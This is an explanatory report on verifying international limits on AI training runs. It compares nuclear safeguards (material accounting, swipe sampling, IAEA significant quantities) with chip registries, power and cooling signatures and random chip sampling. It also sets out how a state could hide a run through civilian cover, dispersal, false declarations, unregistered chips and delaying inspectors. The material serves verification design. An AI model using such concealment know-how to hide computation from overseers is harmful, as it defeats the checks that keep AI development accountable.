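# Hiding AI training from verification: which weapons-program concealment practices would carry over

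## What a hidden training run is, and what a verifier would check

Arms control agreements usually include a way to check that the parties comply. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit to check it. Some states have cheated on these agreements. Iraq worked towards a nuclear weapon in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the Soviet Union continued a large biological weapons program after signing the 1972 convention that forbids one.

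In recent years, several researchers have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence. Most would limit training runs, the computations that produce AI models, which take weeks or months on many chips. Advocates of limits fear that the largest runs could create systems nobody can control. A state could sign such an agreement and still train a forbidden model. Its training run is hidden if the verifier, the body or state that checks compliance, does not know about the computation or mistakes it for something permitted.

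### What a training run needs

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a very large set of examples. The work is almost all multiplication and addition. Ordinary processors do this too slowly, so developers of frontier models (the most capable of their day) use specialized chips called AI accelerators, many of them made by the American company Nvidia. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them close together and join them with very fast links. In distributed training, developers instead train one model on chips at several sites joined by ordinary network links.

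The chips need power continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, or 24,000 megawatt-hours over 100 days. Nearly all of that energy turns into heat, and the cooling equipment needed to remove it makes a large site hard to pass off as an ordinary building.

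A training run also needs data and people. A developer has to collect and filter the examples, and engineers have to keep thousands of chips working together for months, replace the ones that fail and restart the run when it breaks down. Both give a verifier less to count than hardware does. Data is easy to copy and move, and a state can order its engineers to keep quiet, although any of them may still talk. Most proposals therefore start from the chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories.

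### How to measure a run

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation (the letters stand for "floating-point operation"), and the total used in a run measures its size. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. The total follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of running time

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it delivers on the job. It stays below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second (a one followed by 15 zeros) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 of them, gets 40 percent utilization and runs them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

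10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The 40 percent is illustrative, and the total is proportional to it and to each of the other three quantities. Doubling the chips and halving the time gives the same total, so a verifier who knows only the size of a model's training run cannot tell how big a site to look for.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough because it usually leaves out memory and the links between chips, which a large run also depends on. The same number of H100-equivalents can also use different amounts of power, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A 10-megawatt site filled with newer chips therefore holds more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

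### What proposed agreements would restrict

A compute threshold is the amount of computation or hardware above which an agreement's rules apply. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025); *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. "Controlled" means that a run or cluster needs a license under *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, and that it is monitored under the draft treaty.

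| Proposal | Run banned above | Run controlled above | Hardware banned above | Hardware controlled above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

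The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil, Tom Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the largest runs of its day at approximately 10^25 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore ban any run larger than the largest of 2024, and Scher and colleagues would ban runs a tenth of that size. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would allow runs up to a hundred times larger, though developers would need a license from 10^25 FLOP upward. Scher and colleagues also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that improves a finished model.

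The hardware limits of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster in the worked example would be at the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, and at 40 percent utilization it would take almost eight years to reach that proposal's ban on runs of 10^27 FLOP. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, the same cluster would break the ban in less than three days. No inspector could travel to the site, gain entry and understand the job in that time. With a ban that low, the verifier has to find the chips before the run begins, which is why Scher and colleagues start monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents, or about two servers. A single cluster of that size would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the same utilization, so a state would need many of them to cheat quickly.

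Any of these numbers would become outdated, because better algorithms reduce the computation that a given ability requires and faster chips fit the same computation into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering the same dangers, which would leave the verifier searching for smaller and smaller sites.

### What the verifier has to establish

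Verification would begin with a declaration, in which a state lists its chips, sites and training runs. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a declaration's correctness (whether its contents are true) and its completeness (whether anything is missing). This distinction applies directly to AI training, because a state can lie about what the chips in a declared data center are doing or leave the data center out of the declaration.

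Wasil and colleagues name two violations. Unauthorized training covers runs that exceed the agreed FLOP limit or lack a license, which can take place in a legal building. An unauthorized data center breaks the rules by its size, location or equipment, regardless of what it computes. Koopmanschap and Barten instead divide the verifier's work by the status of the chips. The verifier must ensure that monitored chips do no forbidden work, ensure that new chips reach monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody declared. If every new chip reaches a monitored site, the search for undeclared chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first of these tasks to fail as thresholds fall, because the verifier does not know those chips exist.

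Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods, which differ mainly in whose consent they require. National technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote monitoring, need no consent from the suspect. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, customs records, energy data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers depend on access, and an agreement could include challenge inspections, made at short notice at a suspected site. The remaining methods rely on rules about the hardware, such as requiring chips that report their own location or their use for forbidden purposes.

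Two other tools recur in the literature. A chip registry records each AI chip from factory to installation, transfer and disposal, so the verifier can check a declaration against it. Workload classification uses outside signals, such as power draw, to tell whether chips are training a model, serving users or doing other work. It would let inspectors check a data center without seeing the owner's code.

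Wasil and colleagues say all these methods should give early and reliable warning, where "early" means before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage. They concede that no single method is foolproof and that some of the hardware-based ones still need research.

### How things stand in December 2026

No agreement in force both restricts training runs and provides for checking them. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China. China's Commerce Ministry said the two governments held their first talks on AI during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later in September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the dialogue regularly. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred term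 for AI. In closely matching announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said they would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions limits on training, declarations or inspections.

The two governments agreed to talk again by November. They settled on the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report on the preparations. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the session as due that month. Whether the delegations met on the 27th or agreed on anything is unconfirmed.

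Trump and Xi held another summit in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the American side, said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account was vaguer. It spoke of keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The understanding covers only how armies use AI, so a state could comply fully while training a model of any size.

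The dialogue may still produce something useful on other fronts. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). But the incident channel would carry only what a government chose to send, and a government hiding a training run would have no reason to reveal it there. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to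 the most the relationship could support.

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those on overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. But export controls are one government's policy, and while they limit what China can buy, they don't require either country to declare anything and don't restrict American training runs.

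The evidence on AI verification is weaker than the evidence on weapons programs, which comes from real cases in which inspectors succeeded or failed. No verifier has yet inspected a data center under an agreement to limit training, and the evidence on AI consists of draft treaties, engineering estimates and a few tests of detection methods.

### Five ways to cheat, and who is cheating

Five practices from the history of secret weapons programs have a plausible counterpart in AI. A state uses civilian cover when it does forbidden work inside a facility that has a legitimate purpose, which in AI could mean training a model in a commercial cloud data center. Dispersal means spreading the work over many small sites so that none attracts attention, and its AI form would be distributed training. A false declaration misstates what a state owns or does, for example by reporting fewer chips than a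 site holds or by describing a training run as routine service to users. Unregistered hardware is equipment obtained outside the official records, which for AI means chips that never enter the chip registry. Finally, a state can delay inspectors at the gate to gain time for sanitization, the removal of evidence from a site.

A state would probably combine unregistered chips, civilian cover and delay, since unregistered chips are of little use without somewhere to run them. Unregistered chips make the state's declaration incomplete. Civilian cover makes it incorrect, even if every chip on the site matches the registry, and delay could obstruct the inspection.

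The comparison between the two fields assumes that the opponent is a capable state that has signed the agreement and intends to cheat. Wasil and colleagues likewise assume a party that is deliberately hiding data centers or training. A capable state has its own intelligence services, can compel companies to cooperate and can close its airspace to surveillance flights. Because it has signed, it has filed a declaration and accepted some inspections, so refusing to admit inspectors has consequences. The assumption excludes a company that smuggles chips without its government's knowledge. It also excludes a state that never joined, which a verifier could monitor with little beyond national technical means.

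Published estimates of what a verifier could find often make the easier assumption that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten first work out which sites the known methods would detect under that assumption, then treat deliberate concealment separately. They list concealment among the limits of their analysis, as under-investigated and subject to large uncertainty.

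## What gives nuclear work and AI training away

A verifier's chances of detecting a secret program depend on the kind of evidence it leaves. Enriching uranium takes little electricity, but inspectors can weigh the uranium and identify its dust years later. Training a large model takes a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips that only a few companies can make, but the chips look the same after the run as they did before it.

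Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope, or form of the element, that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and modern plants do it by spinning uranium gas at very high speed in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. A state can instead use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and which it then separates chemically.

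The table compares a secret enrichment plant that makes one bomb's worth of uranium a year with a secret training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Trace | Enrichment plant | Training run | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled material | Uranium, which inspectors can weigh | Chips, which inspectors can count | Missing uranium leaves a lasting gap in the accounts; chips keep no mark of past work |
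| Residue | Uranium particles that show how far enrichment went | None known | Years for uranium, even after cleaning |
| Power | About 30 kilowatts | About 10 megawatts | Stops with the work, though electricity records remain |
| Heat and cooling | Slight | Cooling towers or large chillers | Heat stops with the work; the equipment stays until someone removes it |
| Buildings | Can pass for ordinary industry | About 2,000 square metres, plus power and cooling equipment | Until demolition, and afterwards in old satellite images |
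| Suppliers | Mines and equipment makers in many countries | One to three companies at several essential steps | Years, in sales and shipping records |
| Staff | Enrichment and weapons specialists | Engineers who can run very large training jobs | As long as people remember and are willing to talk |
| Product | A fixed amount of metal | A file that anyone with access can copy | Indefinitely in both cases, but only the metal stays countable |

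### Weighing uranium and counting chips

Inspectors have to decide how much missing material would matter. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacturing. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of nuclear material into finished metal components, assuming it had already built the facilities and tested the other parts of the bomb. The IAEA uses these times to decide how quickly its inspections have to detect a diversion.

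| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from used reactor fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | The same |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
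| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a significant quantity is not the minimum for a bomb, although people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore thinks the cost makes any change politically charged, since the agency is chronically short of money.

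The uranium figures date from 1980 and still guide inspections, because physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs. The compute thresholds in the draft AI agreements serve a similar purpose but would have to keep falling. The verifier would also have less time, because the shortest period in the IAEA's table is a week, while the example cluster could break the strictest ban in under three days.

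Inspectors apply the significant quantities through bookkeeping. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how each nuclear facility periodically measures all its nuclear material and reports the type, amount, form and location. The IAEA then compares the report with its own measurements. The stock at the end of a period should equal the opening stock, plus receipts and production, minus shipments and losses. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 200 and ships 180, it should hold 520. If inspectors find 518, the other 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for".

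A small discrepancy is normal in a plant that handles powders and gases, because no measurement is exact. A cheat could try to stay within that error by taking a little at a time until it adds up to a significant quantity. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, and its inspectors look for it by examining the balance over the whole accounting period.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted rather than weighed, so measurement error can't explain a shortfall. Krawec proposes a "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centers that would list chips, memory, servers, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

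A material balance works for uranium because making a bomb removes material from the stock, whereas a forbidden training run leaves every chip in its rack and the count still matches the declaration. To get anything like a similar balance for AI training, a verifier would have to account for chip-hours by working out which permitted jobs used the computing time that the declared chips could supply. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared call for some reporting of compute use, but the owner makes those reports, and the verifier would need other evidence to check them.

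### Dust that survives cleaning

Nuclear inspectors' second advantage is that traces of the material a facility handled can remain after the facility is destroyed. They discovered this in Iraq in the 1990s, when the IAEA had to examine a nuclear facility that bombing had destroyed and could not take its usual measurements. According to Dixit (2016), in *Swipe check*, inspectors wiped cotton cloths over objects from the site and found uranium of every grade, from depleted to highly enriched.

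The method works because every nuclear process releases small amounts of material, however tight its seals, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which analyses such samples. The particles settle on surfaces, and cleaning doesn't remove all of them. Stephan Vogt, who then headed the IAEA's Environmental Sample Laboratory, compared the problem to cleaning a kitchen, where a speck always remains. One speck can be enough, because the laboratory's instruments can detect uranium and plutonium at weights below a trillionth of a gram.

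*Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (Wagman, 2022) describes how inspectors collect swipe samples and how laboratories analyse them. Inspectors first swipe their own clothing, so that analysts can recognise any particles they brought with them. They then work in pairs, with one person handling the used cloths and the other the equipment. Each 10-by-10-centimetre cloth picks up millions of dust particles. The laboratory gives every sample an anonymous label before screening it for radioactive elements, and at least two laboratories then analyse it in more detail. Dixit adds that the IAEA checks the accuracy of the results by mixing in control samples without telling the laboratories which they are.

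Detailed analysis takes two forms. In bulk analysis, technicians dissolve the whole cloth and measure the total uranium and plutonium on it, along with their average composition, which takes three to four weeks. Particle analysis measures the composition of individual grains and usually takes a few days. If a cloth carries thousands of grains of ordinary uranium and one of weapons grade, the average would barely change, but particle analysis could find the weapons-grade grain that the operator cannot explain. The IAEA collected more than 470 of these samples in 2021, and outside laboratories handled about 80 percent of them.

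Inspectors need access to a site to take swipe samples, so the samples usually confirm a suspicion that began elsewhere. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) identified four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran. The IAEA learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies in every case except Iraq, where it was using exceptional powers that the UN Security Council granted after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker cautions that almost all the cases involved states that had not brought into force the Additional Protocol, the 1997 agreement that gives inspectors wider access, so the IAEA may be able to find more for itself than these cases suggest.

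An AI verifier could receive the same kind of tip, but would have no swipe to turn it into proof.

### What remains after a training run

Baker sees no obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling. Chips give off heat whatever they compute. Their power draw may help distinguish training from other work while they are running, but they leave no residue to sample afterwards. Operators keep logs, and a sizeable training run produces plans, code and records of failed attempts. These are useful evidence if inspectors obtain them, but a state can delete a log far more thoroughly than it can clean a centrifuge hall.

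Both technologies have lawful uses. Uranium fuels power stations, and AI chips can train permitted models, answer users' questions or do scientific work. But uranium's enrichment level helps inspectors distinguish civilian from military use. If a plant's operator has declared enrichment to 5 percent and inspectors find particles at 90 percent, they have strong reason to suspect undeclared activity. A chip that has trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one used only for permitted work, such as translating documents.

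The products also differ in how well inspectors can account for them. A state that gives up its weapons program can hand over its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors can check the amount against production records. South Africa dismantled its program and cooperated with the IAEA, which learned from the experience what it takes to verify that nothing remains hidden. A trained model is a file, so if a state surrenders it or destroys it in front of inspectors, nobody can show that no other copy exists.

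Copying also creates a risk for the state, because one engineer could carry out a complete model, which would be far better evidence than a rumour about a building. Using the model could also expose it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 methods, including tests for unexplained gains in ability. Scher proposes these tests for declared AI developers, so they would do little to expose a model that a government kept to itself.

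### Power, heat and buildings

Electricity use, however, helps an AI verifier more than a nuclear one. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort needed to split uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part. The IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235 amount to about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment. Starting from natural uranium, the standard formula gives about 5,400 SWU if the plant's waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, or 4,700 SWU if it contains 0.4 percent, so 5,000 SWU is a reasonable estimate for one bomb.

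The other input is the energy per unit, and 50 kilowatt-hours is a common round number for modern centrifuges:

5,000 SWU × 50 kWh = 250,000 kWh

250,000 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 29 kW

That is roughly what a few dozen homes use. The AI site uses around 350 times more, 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten derive from Nvidia's data sheet for its H100 server. The gap in total energy is smaller, about 100 times, because the run in the earlier example lasts only 100 days.

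The figure of 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU is the least certain number in the calculation. A state building its first centrifuges would probably make less efficient ones, and the figure leaves out the rest of the site. If the plant needed five times as much energy, it would average about 140 kilowatts, still a seventieth of the data center's power. Gaseous diffusion, an older method that pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, takes roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. The United States relied on it for decades. At that rate, enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would take about 1.4 megawatts, only a seventh of the AI site's power. The early enrichment plants also made material for many bombs a year, so they used enormous amounts of electricity, and centrifuges removed most of that trace from nuclear work.

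The ratio of 350 also depends on the size of the AI site. An H100 at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a state could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, in a year with about 80 chips. They would draw some 80 kilowatts, less than three times as much as the centrifuges. A year-long run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the two loosest proposals, would need about 80,000 chips and 80 megawatts. The smallest runs that violate a strict ban are therefore much less visible than the smallest that violate a loose one.

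A large data center's cooling equipment stands out partly because the building is small. A 10,000-chip data center fits into about 2,000 square metres, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but it normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. This clue is weaker at smaller sites, which use the same cooling equipment as hotels and supermarkets.

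Enrichment plants give off some heat too. Baker notes that analysts can look for it in infrared satellite images, or for roofs where snow doesn't settle in winter. He treats such images as only suggestive because there are usually innocent explanations. A large and steady power supply calls for the same caution, because the building may be a cryptocurrency mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

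### A few chipmakers and many uranium suppliers

Making an advanced AI chip takes several steps that very few companies can perform. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to its packaging at a comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that work). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need.

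Uranium has no equivalent bottleneck. Baker describes uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities as relatively decentralized. Centrifuge parts require precise engineering, but firms in many countries can make them, and no supplier holds a position like ASML's. Nuclear verification also starts late in the supply chain. The IAEA's standard agreements don't require accounting at uranium mines and mills, partly because the major producers opposed it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went much further, providing for continuous monitoring of mines, mills and the places that made and stored centrifuges. It also required Iran to seek approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports.

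Monitoring on that scale was exceptional for uranium, but it could be routine for chips. A registry that started at TSMC's packaging lines and the memory makers' factories would cover nearly all new frontier chips before any customer received one. As a last resort, governments could stop production, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible because there are so few factories. They don't believe a secret factory could make frontier chips today, and they expect that to hold for the coming years.

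This is the AI verifier's strongest advantage, but it has gaps. Scher's list of companies making cutting-edge chips includes Samsung, Intel and SMIC as well as TSMC. SMIC is Chinese, so a registry would depend on China allowing monitoring inside its factories. Customers also already own millions of chips, so a state that stockpiled them before signing an agreement would not need to buy any.

In both fields, supply records can contradict a cover story long after a delivery. When the IAEA asked Syria about suspicious material, Syria said it was for shielded radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but Baker notes that the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. Supply records could likewise contradict a state that claimed to have bought thousands of AI chips for a weather service.

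### The people who know

A secret program also depends on people with unusual skills. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, depending on whom one counts. Intelligence agencies could plausibly follow a group of that size and notice when well-known engineers stop publishing or move to an obscure institute, as they might with nuclear physicists.

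That trace may weaken, because AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own researchers. Scher expects that AI systems could be doing a large share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. Fewer people would then be in a position to defect or complain to relatives, and software is harder to find than a person. But a state would still need people to install chips, supply the power and approve the budget.

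Scher also guesses that making forbidden research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The estimate is of little use for judging a state program, whose staff would be breaking the agreement on their own government's orders.

### Baker's optimism and what has changed since

Baker drew a cautiously hopeful conclusion from agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems did fail, including the IAEA's original system, which repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities. Baker acknowledges that this record has an obvious bias, because nobody knows about the secrets that states have kept. He thinks there have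 probably been few such secrets, since states with nuclear weapons usually want others to know and new governments often expose old programs.

From this Baker argued that states could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. They would first need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need an early, limited verification system whose powers they could expand quickly once there was political will. Nuclear verification grew this way, starting with research reactors. His argument applied only to training on large numbers of specialized chips, and it relied on mechanisms inside the chips. His estimate that inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones also assumed that consumer chips would not offer a loophole.

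Later work casts doubt on those assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten expect forbidden work to become possible on consumer graphics chips and scattered machines as hardware improves and developers learn to train over slow connections. Baker had to assume there was no such loophole. Verification proposals have also come to depend less on what manufacturers build into chips. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, all from 2025, combine on-chip mechanisms with devices outside the chip that measure its power use or network traffic. Such devices might cover older chips that have no built-in security, but it is unclear whether they can cover every case.

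The bigger change concerns hidden sites. The obstacles Baker discussed at length were secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, which are mostly reasons a state might refuse inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten set politics aside and still cannot rule out that a state could actively conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to hide.

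Scher is more pessimistic about agreements that restrict research as well as training. He judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs, since chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few of them. He cites a 2025 analysis of the algorithmic advances behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced around half of those advances with less than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a state that wanted to turn its research into a frontier model would still need a large run to find out which ideas work at scale.

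## Checking that declared chips exist and are where they are said to be

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first full account of its nuclear material, saying it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how laboratory work contradicted this. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the americium in a sample shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. Swipe samples from the plant pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium left in the waste also had a different share of plutonium-240 from the plutonium North Korea had presented to inspectors. The shares would have matched if both had come from one batch of fuel.

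These results showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was undeclared. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the amount could have been "grams or kilograms".

Chips leave no such residue, so the verifier needs a second record that the state does not control, such as a chip registry, to contradict a false count. Suppose a state has moved 500 of the 10,000 chips at a site to a secret site. Without a registry, it could declare 9,500 chips, but with one, it has to show inspectors 10,000 or explain where the rest went.

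Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating each chip once and then monitoring it continuously. Inspectors and cameras could do this with existing technology if governments allowed access. Scher and Thiergart expected remote methods to be at least two years away, mainly because the chips would need better protection against tampering.

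### The declaration and the freeze

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a procedure for enforcing American export controls that would also suit an agreement on training. Before a visit, the operator sends a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks (the frames that hold the servers), and shipping and receiving logs. Inspectors compare these with what the verifier already knows. American export records would not be enough, because they show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, not how many are at a site today. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective and document checks as weaker, since people can forge documents.

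Once inspectors arrive, the operator has to stop moving hardware into, out of or around the site until the count is over. Otherwise a state could show them the same chips twice. Suppose it declares 5,000 chips at each of two sites but has only 6,000 in total. If inspectors visit the sites three days apart, trucks could carry 4,000 chips from the first to the second between visits. The verifier has to halt hardware movement at both sites at once, or mark each chip at the first site so that it cannot be counted again at the second.

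A freeze on moving hardware also protects the sample, because staff could otherwise bring in hardware to cover what is missing after inspectors announce which servers they want to see. The chips can keep computing during the freeze, except in the servers that inspectors open. Taking even one server offline can set back a large training run, which often has to stop and restart from its last saved copy. An honest operator will therefore press for a short freeze and a small sample.

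### How many chips to check

At five minutes a chip, ten inspectors would need about ten working days to check 10,000 chips. A random sample is much quicker. The chance that it exposes a shortfall is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the false share (the fraction of declared chips that are missing or fake) and n is the number checked. A chip picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − f, so all n chips are genuine with probability (1 − f)^n. P is the chance that at least one is not. If 5 percent of the chips are missing and inspectors check 59:

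P = 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 1 − 0.048 ≈ 95 percent

Catching a 1 percent shortfall with the same confidence takes about 299 checks:

P = 1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 1 − 0.050 ≈ 95 percent

To be 95 percent confident of catching a shortfall, inspectors need roughly 3 divided by the share of chips that are falsely declared. The size of the site hardly matters unless it is very small. Catching a 5 percent shortfall takes 59 checks whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000, and 45 if it has only 100.

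The 95 percent is the chance of catching a shortfall of that size if there is one, not the chance that the declaration is true. A smaller shortfall could easily go undetected. How small a shortfall the verifier needs to catch depends on how many chips a forbidden run requires. The table assumes a state that declares a million H100s, and 40 percent utilization. Its last column shows how quickly the missing chips could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

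| Missing chips | False share | Random checks for 95 percent confidence | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 percent | 59 | 14 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 percent | 299 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | About 3,000 | 1 month |
| 80 | 0.008 percent | About 37,000 | 1 year |

Under the loosest bans, at 10^27 FLOP, these times are all a thousand times longer. The 50,000 missing chips would then need about 19 months to reach the threshold, so sampling 59 chips nationwide every few months would be a serious obstacle. Under the strictest ban, inspectors would have to detect 80 missing chips in a million, which would take some 3,000 hours at five minutes per chip checked. At that threshold, continuously tracking every chip would work better than sampling.

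### What breaks the calculation

The formula holds only if the operator cannot predict the sample. If inspectors name 59 serial numbers a week in advance, the state can pass by having those 59 chips on site, however many others are missing. Inspectors should draw the numbers after the freeze begins, by a method both sides can watch, such as rolling dice.

Inspectors also need to know where each item came from. When North Korea unloaded its reactor in 1994, the IAEA wanted to pick fuel rods from known positions in the core to learn how long they had been there. North Korea refused and offered rods from the storage pond instead. The IAEA declined because nobody could tell which part of the core those rods had come from, as Albright recounts.

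Another mistake is to treat chips in the same server as independent checks. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, and a state that diverts chips would probably move whole servers. Inspectors who open eight servers and read all 64 serial numbers have made only eight independent checks, which catch a 5 percent shortfall about 34 percent of the time. They should open 59 servers and read one chip in each.

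The result also depends on how well inspectors can recognise a fake. If they recognise only half the fakes they check, the false share in the formula is halved, and 59 checks catch a 5 percent shortfall 77 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of catching it would take about 119 checks.

Honest operators will fail some checks too, because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. If a site's records were a year out of date, 299 checks would find at least one discrepancy about 74 percent of the time even if nobody cheated. The registry therefore has to record replacements quickly, and a single missing chip should lead to questions rather than an accusation.

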